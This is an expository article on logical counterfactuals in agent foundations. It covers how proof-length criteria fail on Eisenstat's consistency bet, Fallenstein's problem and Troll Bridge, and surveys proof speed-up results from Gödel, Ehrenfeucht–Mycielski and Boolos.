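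The last column gives only a lower limit. Writing out A's run means going through every string of up to n symbols. With an alphabet of 20 symbols and n = 1,000,000, there are more than 10^1,300,000 such strings. PA may well have far shorter refutations of φ, but none can be much shorter than a million symbols.

The same construction refutes the version of the conjecture in which "much shorter" depends on some unspecified computable function f, though this requires a family of sentence pairs rather than a single pair. Suppose that f(x) is 10^x and that the misleading proof has 100,000 symbols. For the criterion to apply, every proof of the opposite implication must have more than 10^100,000 symbols. We can ensure this by setting A's search limit to 10^(10^100), which has a short description. For a faster-growing f, we can describe the limit by a short program whose output grows faster still.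 The misleading proof becomes longer only by the length of the description.

Garrabrant's exclusion, as worded, also does not cover the bounded version, because PA now proves φ → ¬ψ. But the intuition that A would have received 10 still depends on the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove.

### Reasoning from an effect to its cause

An intuition that conflicts with a general principle might be wrong, particularly when it concerns programs that reason about themselves. Eisenstat replies by examining how the misleading proof works. Its central step infers "A's search succeeded" from "A returned 1". In the program, the result of the search determines the action, so this step is *backward inference*, which reasons from a supposed action to the facts that must have produced it instead of to the action's effects. The step is logically valid, but it does not match what people mean when they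 ask what would have happened if A had returned 1.

Eisenstat compares this with causal reasoning in *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose rain makes the pavement wet and a wet pavement makes people slip. Seeing a wet pavement is evidence of rain. But to work out what would happen if somebody hosed the pavement down, we use a procedure called graph surgery. We cut the arrow from the rain to the pavement, set the pavement to "wet", and follow the remaining arrows forwards. People become more likely to slip, while the probability of rain stays the same.

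We can draw a similar diagram for the two programs. One arrow goes from the result of the search to A's action, and another from A's action to the payoff. The consistency of PA has an arrow to the payoff and one to the result of the search, since an inconsistent PA would contain every proof A might look for. If we cut the arrow from the search to the action and set the action to 1, PA remains consistent and U returns 10, the answer Eisenstat expected.

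The arrows in this diagram come from reading the code and deciding what depends on what, not from PA. From the code of A, PA proves that A returns 1 if and only if the search succeeds. The two directions of this equivalence need proofs of roughly the same length, so proof length doesn't distinguish cause from effect. Eisenstat concludes that logic has no good analogue of graph surgery yet.

Provable implication shares some simple properties with causal counterfactuals. Every supposition implies itself, and if a supposition implies some further fact, adding that fact to the supposition does not change what follows. The misleading implication meets both conditions. For instance, if we add "PA is inconsistent" to "A() = 1", the payoff is still 0. We therefore cannot use these conditions to detect that one of the steps went backwards.

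Forbidding every inference from an action to something earlier would be too strict. It would rule out Garrabrant's verdict on the closed box in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor acts before the player does. A possible distinction is that the predictor's forecast depends on what the player's decision procedure will return, so an arrow can go from that output to the contents of the box, whereas the consistency of PA does not depend on what A returns. But anyone who uses this distinction must already know which mathematical facts depend on which others, which is the kind of question the criterion was supposed to help answer.

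### Whether the verdict could be right

When he first described the example, Eisenstat raised a possible defence that workshop participants had discussed. Counterfactuals may be relative to a state of knowledge. On this view, "A would have received 10" could be right for us, because we know that PA is consistent however the agent acts. "A would have received 0" could be right for someone who reasons only from the axioms of PA. That person cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent, so they can treat the agent's choice as if it determined whether PA is consistent.

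Eisenstat answered that a lack of knowledge should lead to a lack of conclusions. Someone who reasons within PA could reasonably be unable to tell what would follow from A() = 1, but the criterion gives that person a definite but wrong answer. It also introduces, apparently without basis, a mechanism by which the agent controls the consistency of PA. Eisenstat was not fully confident in this answer at the time, because his first proof relied on a theorem he found opaque in this setting, and he thought the result might make sense once he understood the proof better. The simpler proof exposed the backward step, which counts against the defence.

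The defence is stronger if we read the conditional as a claim about evidence. Suppose a perfectly reliable source announced that A had returned 1. Someone who trusted PA's theorems would have to conclude that PA is inconsistent, because PA proves that implication. So the criterion is right about what the news would show. But A is choosing an action, and the bet isn't bad just because news that A took it would be alarming. Garrabrant's verdict on Newcomb's problem is also most convincing when read as a claim about evidence. A defender who relies on evidence there therefore needs a reason to disregard it here, or must accept that A was right to refuse the bet.

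A reader of the original exchange went further and suggested that the agent could consistently believe that freely choosing the bet would cause PA to be inconsistent, and so cause the payoff of 0. The reader mostly did not accept this and offered it only as a slight defence of the verdict. Even if the belief is consistent, it seems implausible, because whether PA is consistent depends on which strings are proofs, and it is hard to see how one program's choice could affect that.

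### The earlier version with the chicken rule

Eisenstat first described the example in a comment on Garrabrant's conjecture. The agent faced the same choice between a safe 5 and a bet on the consistency of PA, but it was more complicated. It searched for proofs about the possible payoffs from best to worst, checked the safe action before the bet, and followed the chicken rule. Eisenstat noted that the example also works for theories stronger than PA, as long as the bet is on the consistency of a theory that includes the agent's own.

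Most of the first proof went into showing, within PA, when this agent takes the bet:

1. If PA is inconsistent, the bet pays 0, and nothing more needs proving. So suppose that PA is consistent.
2. Because of the chicken rule, PA does not prove that the agent will refuse the safe action.
3. PA easily proves that the safe action pays 5. If it also proved that the safe action pays 10, it would prove that the agent refuses the safe action. By step 2, it does not. So the agent's first search, for a proof that the safe action pays 10, fails.
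4. The agent then looks for a proof that the bet pays 10. If it finds one, it takes the bet. If not, it reaches the easy proof that the safe action pays 5, and takes the safe action.

So if PA is consistent, the agent takes the bet exactly when PA proves that the bet pays 10. The simpler agent A has this rule written directly into its code.

Benja Fallenstein questioned step 2. The usual argument for the chicken rule assumes that PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths. But Eisenstat's proof has to work inside PA, and step 1 assumes only that PA is consistent. A consistent theory can still prove falsehoods, as PA+¬Con(PA) does.

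Eisenstat closed the gap with an argument that assumes only that PA is consistent. Suppose PA proves that the agent will refuse the safe action. This proof can be checked within PA, so PA also proves that the proof exists. From the agent's code, PA then proves that the chicken rule applies and that the agent takes the safe action. PA has now proved that the agent both refuses and takes the safe action, so PA is inconsistent. Eisenstat later added that the proof also needs this kind of argument to show that the agent gets past the chicken rule and begins its search. The simpler agent does not use the chicken rule, so neither issue arises for it.

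Before Eisenstat supplied the missing step, Fallenstein had suggested another way to refute the conjecture, using a problem in which an action's payoff depends on whether PA proves that the agent will not take it. *Troll Bridge* describes a similar problem, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason.

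## Agents that act against proofs about themselves

The false verdict on Eisenstat's bet may come from its unusual payoff, which depends on whether PA is consistent. In two related problems, the trouble comes from the chicken rule instead. An agent with this rule takes an action if PA proves that the agent will not take it, and each problem penalises the agent for acting on such a proof. No such proof exists, so the penalty never applies, but PA still proves that the agent would be penalised if it took the risky action.

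### Fallenstein's problem

Benja Fallenstein had published the first problem before Eisenstat described his bet. An agent chooses between two actions. Action 2 always gives the middle one of three outcomes. Action 1 gives the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. Write □S for "PA proves S", ∧ for "and", and a1 and a2 for "the agent takes action 1" and "the agent takes action 2". The three outcomes then occur under these conditions:

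- Best: P1 = a1 ∧ ¬□¬a1
- Middle: P2 = a2
- Worst: P3 = a1 ∧ □¬a1

Action 1 looks clearly better. If an agent takes it, the statement "the agent does not take action 1" is false, so PA does not prove it if PA proves only truths. A program that takes action 1 without deliberation gets the best outcome.

Like Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm, Fallenstein's agent searches the outcomes from best to worst, trying action 1 before action 2. This search order has the same effect as a chicken rule, because if PA proved that the agent does not take action 1, the agent would take it.

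Let A1 and A2 be the statements that this particular agent takes action 1 or action 2, and let U1, U2 and U3 be the statements that it gets the best, middle or worst outcome. PA proves the sentence A1 → □¬A1, which means "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not". Call this sentence S. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show within PA that S is true if it is provable:

1. Suppose that PA proves S. U3 is the same as A1 ∧ □¬A1, so PA also proves A1 → U3.
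2. Suppose that the agent takes action 1. PA easily proves A2 → U2, so the search must have stopped before reaching that proof. It therefore stopped at a proof of A1 → U1 or of A1 → U2.
3. PA now proves that action 1 leads to two different outcomes. The outcomes exclude each other, so PA proves ¬A1.
4. So if PA proves S, then A1 implies □¬A1, which is what S states.

PA therefore proves S, and with it A1 → U3. If the agent took action 1, PA would prove the false statement that the agent does not take action 1. So the agent takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome.

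Models of PA explain the strange implication. In the ordinary natural numbers, the agent takes action 2. A1 is true only in models with an extra element that satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of ¬A1". In those models, the agent takes action 1 and gets the worst outcome, both because of this supposed proof. PA can verify that a proof of ¬A1 would make the agent take action 1, so in these models PA also proves A1 and is inconsistent. "The agent takes action 1" is therefore equivalent in PA to ¬Con(PA), as in Eisenstat's example, although the payoffs here are not defined in terms of consistency.

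### A wrong answer without a warning

An agent that relies on PA can't answer every question, but a method does little harm when its users can tell that it has given no answer. Fallenstein's earlier post *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes two ways its definition of "this action leads to that outcome" can fail to give an answer. If PA refutes the action, as with the program that always plays Low, there are "not enough counterfactuals". If PA neither refutes the action nor proves an outcome for it, the counterfactuals are "ambiguous". For example, suppose a program always takes action 1, and action 1 pays if PA is consistent. PA proves neither that the program gets paid nor that it doesn't. In both cases, someone who applies the definition can see that it has failed.

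The post calls a problem "fully informative" for an agent if every action leads to exactly one outcome. It then proves that the agent takes the best action, by the definition's standard, in every such problem.

Fallenstein's problem is fully informative. PA proves both A2 → U2 and A1 → U3. It does not refute A2, because A2 is true, and it does not refute A1, because a refutation would make the agent take action 1. So the definition assigns the middle outcome to action 2 and the worst to action 1. The agent's choice therefore counts as good under the theorem, and nothing in this result indicates that one of the two assignments is wrong.

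The proof-length criterion does not reveal the problem either. A1 → U3 has a proof, but A1 → ¬U3 has none, since the two together would refute A1. The difference in proof length is therefore infinite, so the criterion supports A1 → U3 as strongly as it can.

Fallenstein's problem raises a difficulty beyond the fact that every agent does badly at something. Fallenstein considers "evil" problems, each built around a fixed agent, which reward anyone who acts differently from that agent and punish anyone who acts the same way. Every agent fails its own evil problem, even though a very simple program can pass it. But that program is a different agent. If the *same* agent had acted differently, it would still have been punished, because the problem compares the agent with itself. The intuitive answer here matches the provable one. In Fallenstein's problem the two answers differ, since the same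 agent would apparently have got the best outcome by taking action 1.

### The troll under the bridge

Eisenstat devised the second problem, Troll Bridge, and Abram Demski published the standard account in 2019. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and taking a slower path through the stream 0.

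In the purely logical version, the dumb reason is an inconsistent logic, so the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff, and stays off the bridge if it finds no proofs. This is close to Eisenstat's bet, and the Löbian argument about the bet also applies here. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and the agent crosses anyway. PA must then also prove a better payoff for crossing, so it is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

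*Troll Bridge* presents these steps in a different order, first assuming that the agent crosses and then applying Löb's theorem under that assumption. Stuart Armstrong noticed a possible gap, because this is not valid in general. We can close the gap by assuming first that the implication is provable and only then that the agent crosses, as above. We then apply Löb's theorem to the whole implication, with no assumption left open.

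Armstrong also objected that the result seems to depend on the last line of the agent's code, which makes it stay off the bridge by default. Demski thought it was worrying in itself that an agent's good sense might depend on such a detail. He also suggested that, for an agent that crosses by default, the troll could be changed to treat reaching the default as another dumb reason, though he had not checked this variant in detail.

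Demski objects to the logical agent's reasoning about the bridge. The agent should be uncertain about what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain of an explosion. He does not blame it for staying off the bridge, because it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent.

### An agent that can weigh risks

In the probabilistic version, the agent also makes the wrong choice. It has a probability distribution P over sentences, which gives probability 0 to every sentence that PA refutes. It follows these rules:

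1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(not cross) = 0, do not cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff. If they tie, do not cross.

The expected payoff of an action is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities given that the agent takes that action. These probabilities are undefined for an action of probability 0, so the first two rules, which are a probabilistic form of the chicken rule, handle this case separately. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of rule 1.

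Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves L.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses. Either P(cross) = 0, or crossing had a higher expected payoff than not crossing.
3. PA refutes "the agent crosses and does not get −10", so P gives this sentence probability 0. If P(cross) is above 0, the expected payoff of crossing is therefore exactly −10.
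4. The expected payoff of not crossing is 0, which is higher. So the agent did not cross because of rule 3.
5. It follows that P(cross) = 0 and that the agent crossed because of rule 1. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves L, then L is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves L. The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and does not cross. Yet the troll would not have acted, so the agent could have crossed and collected 10. If PA proves only truths, it does not refute "the agent crosses", since a refutation would make the agent cross. As long as P gives positive probability to everything that PA does not refute, P(cross) is above 0 and rule 1 does not apply.

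The size of the loss matters only in step 4, where any loss is enough. Demski replaces −10 with −0.000001 and keeps the reward for a safe crossing at 10. The agent now values crossing at −0.000001, which is still less than 0, so it still refuses to cross. Someone who weighed the risk in the ordinary way would cross if they thought the bridge had more than about a one in ten million chance of holding.

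Being nearly certain that its logic is sound doesn't help the agent. L and the troll's rule together imply that the agent crosses only if P(cross) = 0. To calculate the expected payoff of crossing, the agent ignores every possibility in which it doesn't cross, including all those in which P(cross) is above 0 and the bridge is safe. These possibilities don't affect the result, even if the agent considers them overwhelmingly likely.

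Real reasoners do not know everything that follows from their axioms. Demski claims that this doesn't matter much, because the agent only needs to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. A reader objected that the argument uses "provable" in two senses. If it means "provable in PA", a limited agent may not have found the proof of L, so step 3 fails. If it means "found by the agent", the agent's finite set of proofs does not meet the conditions of Löb's theorem. Demski answered that versions of Löb's theorem exist for bounded proof searches, though they need further assumptions because a limited search might miss the relevant proof.

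### Learning from crossings

Demski regards random exploration as a relative of the chicken rule, and connects the two through a series of similar rules. An agent can take an action when it has proved that it will not, when the action has probability 0, when its probability is below some small threshold, or at random with a small fixed probability. The last three all keep the agent from becoming too sure that it will avoid an action. If acting on the chicken rule is a dumb reason to cross, then so is exploring. The troll can then blow up the bridge in both cases, so occasional random crossings may not show the agent that the bridge is safe.

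The proof adapts easily. Suppose that PA proves that crossing leads to −10 in a certain round, and that the agent crosses in that round. The agent can't have crossed because crossing looked better, so it was either exploring or following the chicken rule. The troll punishes crossing in both cases, so if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then it does. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing leads to −10.

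A simple trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning can also fail to cross. If the troll punishes exploration and the learner starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing, each exploratory crossing confirms that estimate. If it starts with a high estimate, it crosses from the beginning and keeps receiving 10. Demski's later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* uses this difference as a test, under which an agent can reasonably refuse to cross because it began with serious doubts about its logic, but is at fault if it would refuse whatever its initial beliefs.

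A troll that punished every crossing not backed by a record of earlier successes would make the learner fail regardless of its starting point. No agent could build up such a record, however it reasoned. Demski does not count this as a real Troll Bridge problem, because in the original the agent seems to have a way out that it fails to take.

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if they were prices in a betting market. According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross the bridge successfully for a long time and apparently learn that it is safe, but it stops crossing once it finds the Löbian proof. Demski omits the proof of this claim.

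In an earlier post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski sketched a version of the argument above for a related agent, which uses its early beliefs to choose a rule for using its later ones. In this version, each step holds only after the market has run long enough to take the relevant proofs into account. Demski wrote that he had not checked the sketch in detail. Slowing down the early stage delays the failure but does not prevent it.

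A reader did not believe the argument and asked what would happen if one trader began with 90% of the market's money and strongly favoured crossing. Demski replied that if prices jump to certainty as soon as a statement is proved, this trader loses everything at once. If prices only move quickly towards certainty, he could see how the proof might fail, but he would have been surprised if it did. The claim about logical induction has no full proof, so it is less secure than the result for the simpler probabilistic agent.

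### Proof length and conditional probability

According to Demski, Troll Bridge was originally devised as a counterexample to proof-length counterfactuals, which he says essentially generalise chicken rules. An agent with the chicken rule makes sure PA never refutes the action it is considering, then trusts what PA proves about that action. The proof-length criterion treats irrefutable premises the same way, but it also covers premises whose refutations are very long.

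Both approaches guard against proofs that use a refutation of the premise, but the proof of L doesn't use one. It assumes that the agent crosses, infers the only reason the agent could have had for crossing, and derives the explosion from that reason. The criterion accepts L because "If the agent crosses, it does not get −10" has no proof.

Demski describes the result as a catch-22, because the chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs like those in the 5-and-10 problem but exposes it to the proof about the troll. He considers the 5-and-10 kind much more common. Dropping the rule would require some other protection, perhaps a full account of logical counterfactuals, and Demski notes that variants of Troll Bridge defeat some of the candidates.

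Eisenstat argued that replacing provable implication with conditional probability makes no difference. If PA proves φ → ψ, then it refutes "φ and not ψ". Any distribution that gives refuted sentences probability 0 and φ a positive probability must then give ψ probability 1 conditional on φ. In Eisenstat's example, someone who is 99.99% sure that PA is consistent would still have to be certain that the agent gets nothing if it takes the bet.

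This affects *evidential decision theory*, which rates an action by what an agent would expect after learning that it had taken that action. Eisenstat describes the proof-based agent as a special case of it that recommends an action if every reasonable prior would agree on it, and otherwise makes no recommendation. So when the proof-based agent is confidently wrong about a consequence, evidential decision theory is wrong too, whatever reasonable prior it starts from.

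Demski compares Troll Bridge to the *smoking lesion*, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. Smoking is harmless in this story, but a lesion both disposes people to smoke and causes cancer. An evidential reasoner refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion, because it would both make the agent cross and set off the troll. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he finds the usual story unsatisfactory.

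### Whether refusing to cross is sane

Several readers thought the agent reasons well. One of them summarized its argument. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The bridge therefore blows up, so the agent should not cross.

Demski agreed with the paraphrase but not that the reasoning is obviously sane, and he compared it to reasoning about a chess move. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player thinks that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so the sacrifice would fail. The player is assessing the sacrifice badly, by treating the move as evidence of poor skill instead of working out where it leads.

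The reader was not convinced, arguing that a player whose skill varies from day to day could sensibly treat a foolish-looking move as a sign of a bad day and expect more mistakes to follow. Demski conceded this but maintained that the inference is circular if the move looks foolish *only* because of the mistakes that are supposed to follow it.

It is debatable whether the agent on the bridge reasons in this circular way. Demski could see a case that the logical agent does not. It never takes risks and cannot prove that its logic is consistent, so it has a separate reason to think that it would cross only if something had gone wrong. Demski called the probabilistic agent's reasoning "completely wrong", because that agent lacks this separate reason and could cross as a calculated risk.

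Another reader argued that an observer and the agent should use the same implication differently. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. But the agent, while deciding, should consider only the effects of crossing, not what crossing would reveal about its logic. Demski agreed.

A third reader defended the agent's apparent belief that it can control whether PA is consistent. If the agent does something that its source code implies it will not do, then PA has proved a falsehood about a program's output and is inconsistent. A reasoner confined to PA cannot rule this out, so perhaps it should not assume that its choice has no effect on PA's consistency. The reader added that anyone who wants different behaviour should give the agent a different logic. Demski did not find this kind of control absurd in itself. He objected that such agents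 do badly, and that the agent is certain the bridge would collapse only because it accepts a proof that depends on that certainty. In his view, the case against the proof-based agent depends almost entirely on whether the agent is unreasonable to think that it controls PA's consistency.

The numbers in the probabilistic version seem to support Demski's view. The agent gives up a reward of 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001, even if it is almost sure that its logic is consistent. That is harder to describe as caution than refusing to cross a dangerous bridge.

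Another suggestion was that the agent should stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. Demski replied that this requires a rule for when to stop, which is itself hard to find. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, but its beliefs need time to become reliable.

### Blocking the proof

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, broadly meaning any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities. In such a theory, proving L need not lower the agent's estimate of crossing, so the Troll Bridge reasoning fails at step 4. Demski long resisted this argument because he did not know how anyone could determine the correct counterfactuals.

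He had a different reason for wanting an agent's counterfactual expectations to agree with its conditional ones. He argues that whenever they differ, one can offer the agent bets that together guarantee it a loss. Eisenstat came to accept this argument. But if an agent calculates its counterfactuals directly from what it can prove, the troll's argument is likely to work again.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations should agree in the actual situation but be free to differ under a supposition. Suppose the agent has learned from earlier crossings, not from a proof, to have a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing. Under the supposition that PA proves L, its conditional expectation falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation stays at 10, so it crosses for an ordinary reason and the bridge holds. The provability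 of L then no longer implies L, and Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof of L, the agent's conditional expectation can also be 10, so the two expectations never disagree in the actual situation.

The troll could respond by punishing any agent whose two expectations would differ under that supposition. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who reasons differently from an evidential decision theorist, and evidential decision theorists do not cross either. Nobody could then cross, so refusing would no longer look like a mistake.

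The proposal still needs rules that make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent gains experience, without forcing them to match whenever the agent finds a proof. Demski had not developed such rules when he published the idea.

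## Changing the proof system

Garrabrant left the proof system open to exclude counterexamples in which people reject ψ because a stronger system has a very short proof of φ → ¬ψ that PA lacks. Eisenstat's bet seems to be one of these, since PA+Con(PA), which is PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom, proves the intuitive answer in a few lines:

1. Suppose that A() = 1.
2. By the code of U, the payoff after action 1 is 10 if PA is consistent.
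3. PA is consistent, by the new axiom.
4. So U() = 10.

The PA proof of the misleading implication, "A() = 1 → U() = 0", relies on Gödel's second theorem and still works in PA+Con(PA). Patrick LaVictoire argues in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* that any proof of this implication is longer than the four steps above, though he admits he could be missing a much shorter one. If he is right and the difference in length is large enough, the proof-length criterion gives the correct payoff of 10 there.

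This verdict has a much smaller margin than the wrong verdict had in PA, where the margin was infinite because the intuitive answer had no proof. In PA+Con(PA) both implications have proofs, and the margin is the difference in length between a few lines and a formal proof of Gödel's theorem. Even the shorter proof is not tiny, because it contains Con(PA) written out in full, and that formula has to describe what counts as a proof in PA.

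The same is true of Eisenstat's bounded agent, which searches only proofs of at most n symbols. In PA+Con(PA), the payoff of 10 again has a short proof, and the payoff of 0 has a proof of length O(log n). Both proofs must contain n, so the longer one is at most a fixed multiple of the shorter one for every n. In PA, by contrast, the gap in favour of the wrong answer grows without limit as n increases.

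### Whether the exclusion saves the conjecture

Garrabrant's exclusion covers the unbounded example only if the short proof in PA+Con(PA) is the reason people reject the payoff of 0. That proof is certainly the reason to expect 10, but Eisenstat's objection also applies for someone undecided between 0 and 10, because the criterion gives 0 with certainty. His complaint that the proof goes backwards from the action to the search does not depend on a stronger system.

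A more serious problem is that the exclusion is too easy to invoke. For every false φ, the material implication φ → ¬ψ is true, so we can add it to PA as an axiom without introducing any falsehood, and the resulting stronger system proves it in one line. We would then have to decide whether people reject ψ *because of* such a proof, which takes the same intuitions about counterfactuals that the conjecture was meant to explain.

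A defender could avoid this by listing the acceptable extra axioms in advance. Consistency statements are a natural choice, because anyone who trusts PA has reason to accept Con(PA). But Eisenstat's example also works for stronger theories, so the problem recurs for an agent that searches for proofs in PA+Con(PA) and bets on the consistency of that system.

### What an added axiom can do

Adding axioms never makes a shortest proof longer, because every old proof is still a proof. So if the comparison in PA favours ψ, a stronger system S can change the result only by providing a shorter proof of φ → ¬ψ.

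Changing the proof system can give φ a short refutation. By explosion, both implications then have proofs of length at most d_S(¬φ) plus a few routine steps. The criterion then gives no verdict because the two lengths are too close, unless φ → ψ has a proof much shorter than even the new refutation.

The verdict reverses only if the new proof system has a much shorter proof of φ → ¬ψ than of φ → ψ. Since φ → ψ never needs a proof much longer than a refutation of φ, the proof of φ → ¬ψ must be much shorter than any refutation of φ, so it cannot work by refuting φ first.

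Garrabrant's own example can go either way. Suppose that P ≠ NP, but that PA has no short proof of this. In PA, the criterion correctly says that P would equal NP if 3SAT had a fast method. Now consider two true axioms that we might add:

- **"3SAT has no fast method."** This refutes the premise in one line. Both implications follow in a few more, so the criterion gives no verdict.
- **"P ≠ NP."** This gives an immediate proof of "if 3SAT has a fast method, then P ≠ NP", since an axiom holds under any supposition. The opposite implication still needs something like the textbook proof about 3SAT. The criterion now says that P would differ from NP even if 3SAT had a fast method.

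Garrabrant counts the last verdict as wrong whether or not P equals NP. A true axiom can therefore correct the criterion's verdict, as Con(PA) does in Eisenstat's example, or make it wrong. The two axioms about 3SAT are provably equivalent, so the resulting systems have the same theorems. Proof lengths, however, depend on which sentences we choose as axioms, so Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, prefers to speak of proofs from an axiomatization instead of proofs in a theory.

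Pudlák finds this dependence disturbing for the study of proof lengths in general. Even if somebody showed, after great effort, that ZF (a standard system of set theory) has no proof of P ≠ NP short enough to write down, adding the simple and plausible axiom that ZF is consistent might make a short proof possible.

### How much an axiom can shorten proofs

When adding axioms shortens a theorem's shortest proof, the shortening is called *speed-up*. Kurt Gödel described it in 1936 for a series of systems that starts with PA. The next system, second-order arithmetic, adds quantification over sets of numbers, the one after that adds quantification over sets of those sets, and so on. According to *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005), Gödel claimed that for any computable function g, each system has infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof is longer than g(l), where l is the length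 of the same theorem's shortest proof in the next system.

According to *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), Gödel counted steps instead of symbols and never published a proof of his result. Andrzej Mostowski had proved the version for symbols by 1952. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps in ordinary formulations of arithmetic.

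Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, found that a single new axiom is enough. Let α be any sentence that PA does not prove. Their theorem implies that no computable function f satisfies d_PA(θ) ≤ f(d_PA+α(θ)) for every theorem θ of PA. Pudlák's version of the proof is short:

1. Suppose that there is such an f. We can assume that f never decreases.
2. Take any sentence χ. PA+α proves "α or χ" in a few lines, because α is an axiom. We can calculate how many symbols those lines take.
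3. If PA also proves "α or χ", then f gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof in PA. A program can check every string up to that limit, and so determine whether PA proves "α or χ".
4. PA proves "α or χ" exactly when PA+¬α proves χ. The program can therefore determine, for every χ, whether PA+¬α proves it.
5. PA+¬α is consistent, since PA does not prove α. But no program can decide what a consistent theory containing PA proves. So f does not exist.

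Added axioms can therefore change the criterion's verdicts even under the version of the conjecture that requires the longer proof's length to exceed a computable function f of the shorter one's. For any computable f, the argument above gives a χ for which PA proves "α or χ", but only with a proof far longer than f of the sentence's size. Let φ be the negation of "α or χ". Then φ → φ has a very short proof, whereas proving φ → ¬φ amounts to refuting φ, which takes an enormous proof in PA. So in PA, the safest possible verdict, that φ would be true if φ were true, holds by a margin that satisfies f. In PA+α, the refutation takes a few lines, and the margin shrinks to a fixed factor.

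The sentences in this argument are artificial, but consistency statements show the same effect. Let Con_PA(n) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in PA has n symbols or fewer". PA can prove Con_PA(n) for each n, but Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proofs need more than some fixed power of n symbols. Later work, summarised by Buss, puts the length between roughly n/(log n)² and n, up to constant factors. PA+Con(PA) proves the same sentence in O(log n) symbols, because it only has to apply its new axiom to n. The difference can exceed any computable function that PA can prove to be defined everywhere if a short description of a huge number replaces n.

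Eisenstat's bounded agent is another example. Refuting "A() = 1" in PA takes at least about n symbols. In PA+Con(PA), combining the short proof that the payoff would be 10 with the proof that it would be 0 gives a refutation of length O(log n).

### Boolos's inference

The philosopher George Boolos published a striking example of speed-up in 1987. It concerns a function f, an operation s that gives the next number, and a property D. Ketland states the five premises:

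1. f(n, 1) = s1, for all n.
2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x), for all x.
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)), for all n and x.
4. 1 has D.
5. If x has D, then so does sx.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. On the positive integers, the first three premises give f(1, x) = 2x and f(2, x) = 2^x, while f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger still.

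The conclusion follows from the premises in first-order logic, but Boolos estimated that any derivation in a standard system has at least f(4, 4) symbols. In second-order logic, which also allows statements about all properties or sets, the derivation takes less than a page. We consider the set of everything reachable from 1 by repeatedly applying s, and show that applying f to members of this set always gives another member. The set therefore contains f(5, 5), and by the last two premises everything in it has property D.

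Let φ be the statement that all five premises are true but f(5, 5) does not have D, and consider whether 65,536 would still have D if φ were true. In first-order logic, we can prove that 65,536 has D by working up from 1, which takes a long but manageable proof. Refuting φ takes an astronomically long one, so under the criterion 65,536 would still have D, by an enormous margin. In second-order logic, the refutation takes less than a page. The argument about the set also gives the shortest obvious proof that 65,536 has D, and that proof is about as long as the refutation. The margin therefore disappears, and the criterion no longer supports a verdict that seems sensible.

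It is unclear which of the two logics should set the standard. Boolos pointed out that people readily see his inference is valid, and he concluded that no standard first-order system is a good idealisation of how they do it. Ketland gives more ordinary examples. Anyone told that there are 20 people in a room and only 15 handouts sees that some people will have to share. Ketland estimates that a first-order proof that two of 100 people living in 99 houses share a house probably needs more than 10^8 symbols if it doesn't use numbers or sets. With numbers and sets, the proof takes a few lines. So if the criterion is meant to reflect what a reasoner with limited powers has grounds to expect, first-order proof lengths are a poor measure for people.

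The short proof of Boolos's inference is hard for a machine to find without help. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) had to supply shorthand notations by hand. Theorem provers for higher-order logic then discovered the necessary lemmas themselves. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), a single definition is enough for the provers to finish in milliseconds.

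### Symbols, lines and lemmas

Lengths also change when we keep the axioms and alter only the format of proofs. One important choice is whether to allow the *cut rule*, which lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Gentzen proved in 1935 that first-order logic can do without this rule, but proofs without it can be much longer. The following comparison relies mostly on Pudlák's survey:

| Change | Effect on the shortest proofs |
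|---|---|
| Another reasonable way of coding proofs as strings | Polynomial |
| From a system of axioms and a few rules to Gentzen's calculus with cut | Polynomial |
| From proofs that reuse earlier lines to tree-shaped proofs, which repeat them | Polynomial in the usual systems |
| Removing the cut rule | Can exceed any fixed number of repeated exponentials |
| Counting lines instead of symbols | Never a larger count, but one line can be very long |
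| Adding an axiom that the theory does not prove | Exceeds every computable function |

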